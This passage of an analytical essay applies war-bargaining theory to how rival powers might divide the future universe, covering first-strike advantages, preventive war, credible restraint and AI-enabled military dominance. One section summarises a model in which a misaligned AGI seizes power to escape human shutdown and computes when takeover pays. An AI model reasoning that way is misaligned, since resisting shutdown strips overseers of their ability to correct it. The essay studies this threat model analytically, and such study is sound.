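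An agent with logarithmic values and no other wealth would give up about 13% on this bet, and one with square-root values about 7%. So at $10 million the frontier models behave roughly like such agents. But a logarithmic agent would give up the same 13% at every scale, whereas the models became more cautious as the stakes rose. The data don't show whether their caution would keep increasing up to the value of a galaxy.

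Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a cautious model dislikes risk or thinks the extra money would be of little use. They tested only even odds, so their results are weak evidence about a leader with a 99% chance of winning. They also warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it acts.

One of their findings makes it harder to forecast how an AI would bargain on someone's behalf. Claude Opus 5 valued an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and at about 8 when choosing for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the gamble the same in both cases. A state that relied on one of these models to negotiate could get a different attitude to risk by choosing a different supplier.

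### Whether expansion favours linear values

Even if few agents have linear values at first, those agents might end up with most of the universe, because they will keep sending out spacecraft to claim more galaxies after groups content with one have stopped. Forethought makes a related argument that patient people, who care about the future as much as the present, save more and perhaps have more children, so their share of wealth and population grows even if they don't persuade or conquer anyone.

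But patience and linear values are different. Someone who wants to live comfortably forever is patient but satiable, and a linear agent might be in a hurry. Forethought's argument that linear values will spread therefore works only if the two usually go together. Forethought also raises two objections to relying on patience to produce altruists. Patient people may be selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology, and the important decisions may come too soon for slow differences in growth to matter.

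A satiable group might also expand to keep its neighbours at a distance or to guard against accidents. It would then look to outsiders as if it valued resources linearly, even though it would trade distant galaxies for a reliable guarantee of safety.

Salamon thinks most AI systems people could design would value extra resources at a diminishing rate. Her examples are AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a maximum number. If the maximum is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, but if the maximum is about what the universe can hold, it prefers the gamble. An AI with a far higher maximum may care most about the tiny chance that unknown physics would give it access to vastly more resources. It would then want enough resources to run the experiments that could find such physics, and twice as many galaxies would not make it twice as likely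 to succeed.

The timing of the deal matters most here, because expansion can change who holds the universe only after the spacecraft have left. Rivals who agree on a division before launch bargain according to the values they have at the time. If the borders hold, a satiable side keeps its share however fast its neighbour would otherwise have expanded.

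## What an advantage to the side that strikes first does to a deal

So far, the rivals have compared a deal with an open war whose odds don't depend on who starts it. If surprise improves the attacker's odds, each side must also value the deal more than a surprise attack on a rival that is keeping the peace.

Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave him alone than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Neither can rely on punishing an attack later, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate, and the loser of a war for the universe couldn't either.

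Let pf be the leader's chance of winning if it strikes first, and ps its chance if the weaker side does. Its chance in an open war, p, lies between the two. The first-strike advantage is pf − ps, and it is the same size for both sides, because the weaker side's chance rises from 1 − pf to 1 − ps. With Fearon's fixed costs, the leader keeps the peace only if its share is at least pf − cA, and the weaker side only if the leader's share is at most ps + cB. Some share can satisfy both only if

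pf − ps < cA + cB.

In the $100 example, the two sides' costs total 40% of the prize, so no peaceful split is acceptable to both once the side that strikes first has a 70% chance of winning and the other has 30%.

Fearon points out that agreements both sides prefer to war still exist beyond this limit, since they cannot both strike first. But under every division, at least one side would do better by attacking first. Powell treats this as the same problem that causes preventive wars, a large and rapid shift in power, except that here the attack itself produces the shift.

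Technology can also favour attackers without creating this problem. If it only reduces the resources needed to attack, it narrows the range of acceptable deals. If it makes total victory and total defeat likelier than stalemate, war frightens both sides more, and Fearon thinks deals may then become easier to reach.

### The limit when war destroys part of the prize

With linear values and a destruction fraction d, a surprise attack is worth pf(1 − d) to the leader and (1 − ps)(1 − d) to the weaker side. Both can have at least that much in peace only if

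(1 + pf − ps)(1 − d) ≤ 1, which gives pf − ps ≤ d/(1 − d).

If war destroys 1% of the universe, a first-strike advantage of just over one percentage point rules out every deal. If it destroys 10%, the limit is about 11 points. If it destroys half, some deal is possible even if whoever strikes first is certain to win.

The condition is very hard to meet when d is small. In the earlier example of a war that delayed expansion by fifty years, two linear rivals could not keep any division if surprise improved the attacker's odds by even one in a hundred million.

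Logarithmic values make deals much sturdier. With Forethought's stakes of 10,000 to 1, the condition is

10^(4pf) + 10^(4(1 − ps)) ≤ 10,000.

If striking first gives either side a 90% chance of winning and waiting too long leaves it with 10%, each side demands about 3,981 units, and a deal is still possible because the total covers both demands. At 95% and 5%, each demands about 6,310, and the total can't cover both. For evenly matched rivals, a deal is possible only if striking first, rather than waiting too long, raises a side's chance of winning by no more than about 85 percentage points. If the stakes were 10²⁰ to 1, that limit would be about 97 points.

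The table compares the two kinds of rival. Its figures for logarithmic rivals are for a war that destroys nothing, and these rivals can reach a deal if their demands total no more than 100%.

| Leader's chance if it strikes first | Leader's chance if struck first | Advantage | Least destruction that leaves linear rivals a deal | Total demands of logarithmic rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 10 points | 9.1% | 3.2% |
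| 90% | 10% | 80 points | 44.4% | 79.6% |
| 95% | 5% | 90 points | 47.4% | 126.2% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 9.5 points | 8.7% | 95.5% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 49.9 points | 33.3% | 100.1% |

### Surprise at lopsided odds

A leader with a 99% chance in an open war can gain at most one percentage point from surprise, because no chance exceeds 100%. The weaker side's 1% chance can rise much more. In the fourth row of the table, surprise raises the leader's chance only from 99% to 99.5%, but it raises the weaker side's from 1% to 10%.

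If war destroys 1%, a linear weaker side in that row would refuse any share below 9.9% of the universe, ten times the minimum it would accept without surprise. That leaves the leader at most 90.1%, but it would expect 98.5% from attacking first. No deal works, almost entirely because the weaker side could strike first. The leader may still be the one that attacks, since it has much more to lose than the weaker side from being caught unprepared.

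A deal is easier to reach when the weaker side's wants are limited. If it wants no more than 0.1% of the universe, a guaranteed 0.01% is as good to it as a 10% chance of victory, while the leader could concede up to about 1.5%.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A side that does not want to attack may still do so because it expects to be attacked. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether these fears can reinforce each other until two rational rivals go to war, even if the initial temptation to strike first was too small to make either attack. He imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

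In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) models this as a game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being caught by one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through error or madness. Both sides know these chances and otherwise act rationally. If both chances are below 50%, neither side chooses to attack, and the fear doesn't build. If either chance is above 50%, both sides attack immediately, even if one of them would never have attacked irrationally.

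To add the same fear to the model of dividing the universe, suppose each side thinks there is a chance q that the other will attack whatever the terms. A side that waits now risks being caught by an attack, so each side needs a larger share to make waiting worthwhile. The largest first-strike advantage at which linear rivals can still make a deal falls to (1 − q) × d/(1 − d). With d at 10% and q at 20%, the limit drops from 11.1 points to 8.9, so fear makes a deal harder to reach but doesn't make war certain.

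Schelling found that the spiral returns if fear changes how likely a side is to attack by mistake. Warning systems have this effect because a commander who expects an attack will act on weaker evidence, which reduces the risk of missing a real attack but increases the risk of answering a false alarm. The rival sees that risk and makes its own system more sensitive. The process may then settle down or keep escalating, depending on the numbers.

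According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), worries about a first strike might make states quick to use force in a crisis, even if those worries were unjustified.

There is little historical evidence that a first-strike advantage alone starts wars. Fearon notes that European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but did not reason that one side would attack whatever they agreed. They had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages usually make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. In 1914, a few costly signals of intent, chiefly from Germany, Austria and Russia, were enough to commit both sides to war. Rivals with new weapons would lack the reassurance of having already lived with them in peace.

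### An AGI that humans might switch off

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a misaligned AGI that can either work under human control or seize power. Under control, it earns one unit of reward per step, and at each step there is a 1% chance that humans shut it down for good. It values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's. Staying under control is then worth 50.25 units. Seizing power always succeeds and is worth 99 units minus a one-off loss. The AGI therefore seizes power if that loss is below 48.75 units.

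Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AGI and shutting it down before it acts. He argues that if the AGI loses nothing by fighting, humans will expect betrayal and strike first, so no peaceful equilibrium exists.

Saklakov's case is the most extreme one possible under the first-strike condition. The AGI is certain to win if it moves first and gets nothing if humans do, so the advantage is 100 points. Linear rivals could divide resources peacefully only if a war would destroy at least half of what they were dividing, and logarithmic rivals with Forethought's stakes could not do so at all. Saklakov's pessimism is reasonable for this case, but it depends on his assumption that a takeover never fails. The condition leaves room for deals when outcomes are less certain.

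His model also contains no resources to divide. The AGI earns the same reward per step whether it is free or under control, so all it gains from a takeover is safety from shutdown. If the chance of shutdown were zero, staying under control would be worth 100 units and the AGI would never fight. If the chance were 0.1% per step, it would fight only if the cost were below about 8 units. A believable promise not to shut it down would settle the dispute, which makes this the kind of commitment problem Fearon describes. Humans would have good reason to hesitate to make that promise, because they would be giving up their ability to correct an AGI whose goals conflict with theirs.

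Making the AGI prefer peace doesn't completely remove the danger. Saklakov describes a game with both a violent and a peaceful equilibrium, and if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still the best reply. Fearon thinks two states can easily solve this kind of problem by talking, since both want the same outcome. It may be harder when one party is an AI whose statements humans have little reason to trust.

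### Lowering the advantage

During the Cold War, the main remedy was to build forces that could survive an attack and strike back. Schelling argues that the nuclear balance is stable only if neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to retaliate. For retaliation, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving.

More weapons can make the balance safer. In one of Schelling's examples, each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and the defender needs about 100 left to retaliate. To prevent retaliation, the attacker needs just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960), arms control of this kind aims to make retaliatory forces more secure, which need not involve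 disarmament.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple formula for the effect of retaliation. A first strike succeeds with probability π, brings damage D if it fails and costs I in any case, so it pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth about 12 when π is 0.9 and 910 when π is 0.1. The paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this protection, because whoever gets there first will dominate the other side in every domain and leave it unable to retaliate. That is true only if the winner can disarm its rival before the rival responds.

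Retaliation may also deter less when the prize is the universe. Schelling compares the nuclear balance to an exchange of hostages, with each side holding the other's population. The threat deters governments that care about their people, and in Fearon's model it raises the costs of war, cA and cB. An attacker that wanted only galaxies would lose almost nothing it valued if its cities were destroyed. The other side's surviving forces would deter it only by reducing its chance of winning.

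When the odds are lopsided, the leader can do most of this without an agreement, because the advantage of striking first comes mainly from the leader's own vulnerability. In the earlier example, suppose the leader protected its forces so well that a surprise attack lowered its chance of winning to 98.5% instead of 90%. The advantage would shrink from 9.5 points to 1, just inside the limit for a war that destroys 1%.

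Better warning gives the defender time to respond, but it helps only if it doesn't produce more false alarms. Schelling shows that two rivals who are equally likely to launch a deliberate attack would be better off with no warning systems than with the ones they would choose separately. He suggests that the richer side might pay to improve its rival's system, as a business partner might buy the second padlock for a shared vault when the other partner can't afford one.

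Inspection can reassure a rival that nobody is preparing an attack, which was the idea behind the American "open skies" proposal of 1955. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can learn how long a commander will wait before responding to an alarm. An agreement on how long commanders must wait is also hard to enforce, because the other side might not discover a breach until war began.

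### When the rivals disagree about the odds

The first-strike condition also applies when surprise is worth nothing but the rivals disagree about who would win. Each side demands what it thinks war is worth to it. If the leader puts its own chance at pL and the weaker side puts the leader's chance at pW, linear rivals can make a deal only if

pL − pW ≤ d/(1 − d).

Suppose a leader thinks it has a 99.9% chance of winning, and its rival puts the leader's chance at 95%. Both agree that the leader will almost certainly win. But if war would destroy 1% of the universe, the leader demands 98.9% and the rival demands 4.95%, which add up to more than 100%. A deal could satisfy both only if war would destroy at least 4.7%. On a logarithmic scale with Forethought's stakes, the same two estimates still leave a small surplus of 0.9%, because the rival would settle for less than two units out of 10,000.

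At extreme odds, then, rivals with linear utility have to agree very closely on each side's chance of winning. A leader may put its chance of losing at one in a thousand while its rival puts it at one in twenty, and both may be reading the same evidence reasonably. Goldstein expects disagreements about strength to be especially likely between humans and AI systems.

Surprise and disagreement also add together. Whether a deal is possible depends on the gap between the leader's estimate of its chance if it strikes first and the rival's estimate of the leader's chance if the rival strikes first. Fearon's account of the war between Russia and Japan in 1904 includes both effects. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance if Japan attacked immediately. If "almost sure" meant 95%, the gap was 45 points, and for linear rivals the war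 would have had to destroy at least 31% of the prize for any deal to be possible.

The Japanese knew much more about both armies than the Russians did, and they were willing to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A weaker side whose best hope is surprise has the same problem, because it most needs to hide the evidence that would earn it a better offer.

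## Whether the leader would keep its promise once victory is assured

Two rivals who agree on the odds and don't fear surprise may still fail to make a deal if the odds are about to change. The resources they are dividing lie almost entirely in the future, so the leader can't hand over the weaker side's share today. It can only promise to leave that share alone later, when the leader may be strong enough to take it.

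### Why the weaker side might attack now

Powell considers two sides dividing benefits that arrive period by period. They can divide today's benefits, but neither can bind itself to a future division. The side that expects to grow stronger wants to persuade its opponent not to attack in the meantime. It can offer all of today's benefits and promise some of tomorrow's, but the opponent will believe the promise only up to the share that the stronger side would later give up rather than fight. If today's benefits and the believable promise together are worth less to the opponent than fighting now, it starts a preventive war.

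Suppose both rivals have resource-linear values and a war would destroy 1% of the universe (d = 0.01). The leader is close to a breakthrough that will raise its chance of winning from 60% to 99%, so the weaker side's chance will fall from 40% to 1%. War now is worth 0.4 × 0.99 = 39.6% of the universe to the weaker side. After the breakthrough, by the concession formula, the leader would give up at most 1.99% to avoid a war. The weaker side therefore attacks now unless the leader can commit to giving it at least 39.6%. Both would do better under a lasting division that gave the weaker side between 39.6% and 40.6%.

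The weaker side would get at most 0.0199. If the rising side makes all the offers, as in the model in Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, the weaker side would get only 0.0099.

Transferring resources in advance could close the gap in principle. By Powell's formula, before the breakthrough the weaker side would have to receive about 38% of the value of everything and use it up, so that the leader couldn't take it back. Nobody has that much to hand over before the first spacecraft leave. Powell notes that loans or foreign aid can help a side that has too little to offer today, but a loan here would have to be worth several billion galaxies, and no outsider has those resources.

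When both sides are patient, preventive war follows if the shift in the odds, multiplied by 1 − d, is larger than d. With d at 1%, a shift of just over one percentage point is enough, and the shift in the example is 39 points. The same threshold applies to a first-strike advantage.

Spreading the shift over time would not help. Suppose the leader's odds improved by one percentage point a year for 39 years. Each step would be within the limit, but almost all the galaxies would be unclaimed at the end, so the weaker side would still be comparing 39.6% with less than 2%. *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation on bargaining between states, finds more generally that relatively slow shifts in power can cause preventive war.

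History offers little evidence about shifts this large. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts between states exceedingly rare. The side that fears decline may also be the one ahead. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose. Powell reads this as Eisenhower weighing a preventive war before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, though the United States did not attack.

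Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, argue that this theory of war is incomplete because it does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example, fighting does solve it, since the winner takes everything. But if the weaker side could only wreck the leader's laboratories, the leader would rebuild them and the same danger would return, so an attack would be worth much less than 0.396.

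### Promises that keep themselves

A promise is self-enforcing if the leader would lose by breaking it. If the weaker side would fight to defend its share s, the leader will keep its promise as long as s is no larger than the largest concession it would accept, (1 − p) + pd, calculated with the odds after the breakthrough instead of today's. To make the leader respect a larger share, the rivals need a penalty that applies only if it breaks the promise and reduces its payoff by at least the excess, s − (1 − p) − pd.

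The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for a resource-linear leader, as a percentage of the accessible universe. The figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from a source.

| Promised share | p = 0.9, d = 0.01 | p = 0.99, d = 0.01 | p = 0.9999, d = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | 0.08% |
| 1% | none | none | 0.98% |
| 10% | none | 8.0% | 9.98% |
| 39.6% | 28.7% | 37.6% | 39.58% |

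The assumption that the weaker side would fight is a strong one. With a 1% chance of winning, a weaker side that values resources linearly expects only 0.99% of the universe from a war. If the leader demanded everything above that, giving in would be as good as fighting. A leader that knew this could break a promise of 1.99% and take back about half of it without a war. The weaker side can protect that half only by making its resistance certain, for example by leaving its defence to machines it cannot call off.

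A weaker side with modest wants is much easier to reassure. Suppose 0.1% of the universe would satisfy it completely. With a 40% chance of winning today, it values war as much as a guaranteed 0.04%. After the breakthrough, the leader would rather leave it the full 0.1% than fight, because the leader would lose an expected 1.99% by going to war. The weaker side can therefore let the breakthrough happen if it thinks the leader is more than about 40% likely to keep its promise.

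Logarithmic values have a similar effect. By Forethought's formula, a side with a 40% chance of winning would accept about 40 of the 10,000 units at stake, or 0.4%, which is well within the 1.99%.

Preventive war is therefore mainly a danger when the weaker side's values are close to linear, or when p is so high and d so low that the leader would not voluntarily keep a promise of even a modest share. In the last column of the table, the leader would keep a promise of at most 0.02%, half of what the satiable side would demand today.

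A satiable side's weakness is that it gives in easily. Once its chance of winning had fallen to 1%, it would rather accept 0.001% of the universe than fight. A way to guarantee its resistance would therefore matter even more to it than to a linear side.

### Demonstrating restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They want to avert a preventive war like the one in the example because it would probably be extremely costly for the United States even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes built its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win.

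Two problems make such a promise hard to believe. The power shift problem is that penalties for breaking it that look large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that the state's intentions may change, either because a new government wants something different or because the same government grows more aggressive as it nears dominance.

Patell and Guest express the type shift problem as a limit. An adversary refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is at most c/V, where c is what the adversary would lose by fighting a preventive war and V is what it would lose if trampled. Suppose the leader in the example promises 40.6%, the most it would concede today. The weaker side would lose one percentage point by attacking and about 39.6 if the promise were broken, so it would wait only if the chance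 of the leader turning aggressive were below about 2.5%. A state that counted the deaths of its own people would tolerate much more risk. If a war now were half as bad for it as being trampled, it would wait unless that chance exceeded 50%.

A government may also have its own reasons to break a promise that is good for the country. In one of Powell's models, the ruling faction controls most of the country's resources but must give its domestic rivals enough to stop them from rebelling. Winning a war may improve the faction's chance of staying in power. Suppose the rivals must get a fifth of the resources and the faction has an 80% chance of staying in power if it keeps the peace. With p = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the formula implies that no deal can satisfy both the faction and the other country if victory would raise that chance by more than about 1.2 percentage points. The temptation grows as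 victory becomes more certain and the war less destructive.

Most of the usual ways for a state to show good faith fail here. Spending money now is weak evidence of restraint, because an aggressive state would spend it too. The aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does, since it plans to exploit its advantage afterwards. Committing to future spending that the state can't avoid is weak evidence for the same reason.

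A state can instead tie its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its word. In Patell and Guest's model, this restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from dominance, which matches the penalty condition above. The standard example is a loss of reputation, but a state with a decisive advantage need not fear what other countries think of it, and its own voters may not punish a leader who gained by deceiving a foreign adversary.

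Some measures are available now, though none is strong by itself. The United States could give Congress more control over first strikes, or write respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications that define how its AI systems should behave. Patell and Guest show how easily a law might fail to cover a first strike. One war-powers bill, introduced in 2014 and never passed, defined a significant conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. A first strike by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over within a week.

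A more concrete penalty is escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the United States would forfeit by breaking its promise. If it got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest housing AI chips in another jurisdiction, where American users could use them remotely and the host could destroy them. To protect a 39.6% share in the example, the forfeited assets would have to be worth 37.6% of the accessible universe, far more than anything on Earth. Chips would help more if losing them reduced the leader's chance of winning.

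Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling difficult or impossible instead of increasing the leader's losses from it. One version would keep AI systems from having dangerous capabilities or make them refuse to use them. Another, called an active shield, is a weapon that works only in response to an attack or cannot operate inside a rival's territory. For a 39.6% share to be self-enforcing in the example, these limits would have to hold the leader's chance of winning a war it started to about 61%, which would mean canceling nearly all of the breakthrough's military effect.

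Such a broad guarantee would be extremely hard to verify. An adversary would have to be sure that the leader had no secret AI systems, and that permitted systems would neither help design new weapons nor build successors without the same limits. The leader might also trick an active shield into falsely detecting an attack.

Automatic degradation would lock or destroy the leader's most important assets if sensors detected the leader launching a first strike. The closest precedent is the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a rival might fake evidence of a strike to disable the leader's forces.

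Patell and Guest conclude that a promise of restraint is hard to make credible when adversaries are confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would use it to trample them. They think this is much easier under realistic uncertainty. An adversary might doubt that such an advantage is possible, or might expect to catch up before long. In the second case, the promise would have to last only until the adversary caught up.

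How much uncertainty helps depends on what the adversary wants. If the weaker side in the example expects the full 40.6% without the breakthrough and 1.99% with it, it attacks now if it puts the chance of the breakthrough above about 2.6%. So uncertainty does little to calm a rival that wants as many galaxies as possible. It should do far more to calm a state that dreads war, the kind of adversary Patell and Guest have in mind.

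### Devices for enforcing a division

Forethought looks for ways to hold two great powers to a division of future resources when no higher authority can enforce it. One is balanced growth, in which both sides expand at the same rate and each retaliates against small breaches by the other. This works only if each side can see the other's capabilities, no single breach could be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a partial model. Satellites and on-site inspections let each side check the other's compliance, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both remained vulnerable.

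Balanced growth cannot restrain a leader that already has a 99% chance of winning, because it is meant to stop either side from getting that far. The margin for error may also be small. If a war would destroy 1% of everything, two rivals that value resources linearly could tolerate a hidden gain of only about one percentage point in the odds of winning. Forethought worries that one side could develop the decisive technologies in secret.

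Deals that expire and are renegotiated in stages have a similar weakness. The leader would gain less by breaking one, but its odds of winning might reach 99% before the next round, when it would concede at most 1.99% of whatever remained. A weaker side with linear utility that expected this would have almost as much reason to attack before the first agreement expired as it had before signing it.

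Automatic retaliation is more useful when the odds are lopsided. Each side could put AI systems in charge of its response and instruct them to retaliate even when this no longer served any purpose. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, but expects AI to match the response to the size of the breach. Such a system would prevent the weaker side from giving in, so it would protect a share of up to the full 1.99%. It could protect 39.6% only if retaliation would destroy about 39% of the universe.

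A power could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the agreement. They would restrain even a leader with overwhelming odds, provided it could not remove them first. But the other side has to verify that the systems work this way, which Forethought notes is a difficulty.

A jointly built enforcer does not rely on the weaker side's strength. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial military controlled by AI systems that must uphold the agreement. A world police force has never been practical, partly because everyone would compete to capture it, but AI systems designed by both powers might in principle be tamper-proof and easy to inspect.

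The leader's odds against the weaker side would then matter much less than its odds against the enforcer. To secure a 39.6% share with d at 1%, the enforcer would have to limit the leader's chance of winning to about 61% or less. The enforcer would therefore need technology as good as the leader's, and the leader would have to keep supplying it.

Building the enforcer could be dangerous too, because each side would have to give up forces before the enforcer was ready. Powell finds that when concessions change the balance of power, war is certain only if a single concession shifts the odds by at least d/(1 − d). The rivals might therefore transfer their forces in matched steps, each shifting the odds by less than a point. Forethought also suggests that they could gradually merge functions and come to depend on each other, as European countries did with trade and currency.

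Forethought is fairly unsure whether any mix of these devices would hold, but is more hopeful than not. It adds that an attractive enough deal can be worth making even if it might collapse. This is true for rivals with logarithmic values. A weaker side with a 40% chance of winning today, promised half of everything, would wait rather than fight if it thought the promise was more than about 43% likely to hold. A weaker side with linear values, promised 40.6%, would have to be about 97.5% sure.

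The rivals could also own the most powerful AI jointly, so that neither made the breakthrough alone. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, work out how such a system should treat owners who disagree about the facts. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. An even split gives each 20, but if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

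This follows from a general theorem. Suppose the AI's policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. The AI must then adjust the weight it gives each owner according to how well that owner predicted what the AI has observed.

Rivals who disagree about who would win a war are in Alice and Bob's position, and such a system could give both a reason to sign. Suppose they have logarithmic values and start with weights of 60 and 40. If the AI then observes something that the leader thought 90% likely and the weaker side thought 10% likely, the weights become about 93 and 7, and their shares of the resources change in the same proportion.

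Critch and Russell add that such contracts could lead to more successful negotiations only if the owners remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave the case where owners keep some control over the system to later work. That case matters most when one owner is nearly certain to win a fight. If the leader had a 99% chance of seizing the AI and everything it managed, and the fight would destroy 1% of the total, joint ownership alone would protect no more than 1.99% for the other owner.

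## How certain victory can be

Most results for lopsided odds assume a win probability of 0.99 or 0.999 that both sides know. People who study nuclear weapons and AI disagree about whether any rival could come that close to certain victory. Even a rival with a 99% chance of winning might be unable to tell it from a 98% chance.

### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose a leader believes its chance of winning is 99%, but it is actually 98% or 100%. The table gives the consequences, calculated from the earlier formulas. The two linear columns assume a war that destroys 1% of the universe, and the logarithmic column assumes Forethought's stakes and a war that destroys nothing.

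| Leader's true chance | Least a linear weaker side accepts | Largest concession, linear leader | Largest concession, logarithmic leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.98% | 2.98% | 16.8% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 1.99% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

If the stronger side's true chance of winning is 98% rather than 99%, the weaker side's claim doubles from 198 million galaxies to 396 million. If the stronger side is certain to win, the weaker side has no claim. At even odds, a one-point error would change the claim by only a fiftieth.

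A leader can be nearly certain of victory only if it is also nearly certain of its analysis. More careful calculation can't remove this problem, because the method of calculation may itself be wrong. Suppose a leader's analysts put its chance of victory at 99.99%, but the leader thinks there is a 2% chance that they have missed something important and the odds are actually even. Its overall chance of victory is then about 99%. If war would destroy a ten-thousandth of everything, the most a linear leader should concede to avoid it rises from 0.02% to 1.02%, about fifty times as much.

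### The case that AI could give a decisive advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military dominance that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries with weapons such as advanced drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, but nuclear-armed rivals could still retaliate. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the state's mercy. Only the second level would make the probability of victory against a nuclear power close to 1.

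*Superintelligence Strategy* lists several ways AI might give a state a decisive advantage. AI could make the oceans transparent to locate submarines, find every mobile missile launcher, mislead an enemy with elaborate deceptions, or design a missile defence that stops any retaliation. The paper adds that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so some of the decisive weapons may be ones that nobody can foresee. It compares a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

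*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions that would have to hold for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. Its military capability would have to grow too quickly for rivals to keep up, and the new capability would have to undermine nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions without defending them, because they aim to show that a race would be dangerous even on the racers' own assumptions.

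Others argue that these conditions could be met. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents, if AI improved explosively. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports the idea that a small lead could compound, since chip production and algorithms have many orders of magnitude of growth left. The leader could also interfere with its rivals' AI programmes while it built up its forces. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation.

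But a state must first build such a lead, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to sabotage any project that aims at a strategic monopoly. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on datacentres, and they think the threat of it already restrains the leading AI powers. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might believe that they could win the race themselves. That last belief requires a close race, in which nobody is sure of victory.

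A leader that bargains before its project is finished has to account for the risk of losing it. Suppose the finished system would give the leader a 99.9% chance of winning, but there is a 20% chance that rivals will wreck the project first and return the odds to even. The leader's overall chance of winning is then about 90%. If war would destroy 1% of everything, a leader whose utility is linear in resources should concede up to 11% now to avoid war, compared with 1.1% once the system works.

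### Whether retaliation would survive

James Fearon, whose bargaining model is central to this subject, doubts that AI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) covers every level of AI up to superintelligence. He argues that it is extremely hard for any state to escape the danger of losing its major cities. A country without advanced AI could still deliver nuclear weapons by missile, or smuggle them into an enemy's cities in advance. As long as it could destroy some of an invader's cities, invading it would be dangerous, however good the invader's drones were.

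Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reach a similar conclusion. On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they discussed the three ways a state might escape retaliation: destroying all of a rival's weapons, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles.

- **Submarines.** Seawater blocks radar, submarines make very little noise, and an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find them all at the same moment.
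- **Mobile launchers.** AI would probably help most here, by sorting through satellite images and intercepted signals. But the defender could respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster.
- **Communications.** The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible route for AI and the hardest to assess. Even a successful attack might not be enough, because British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed.
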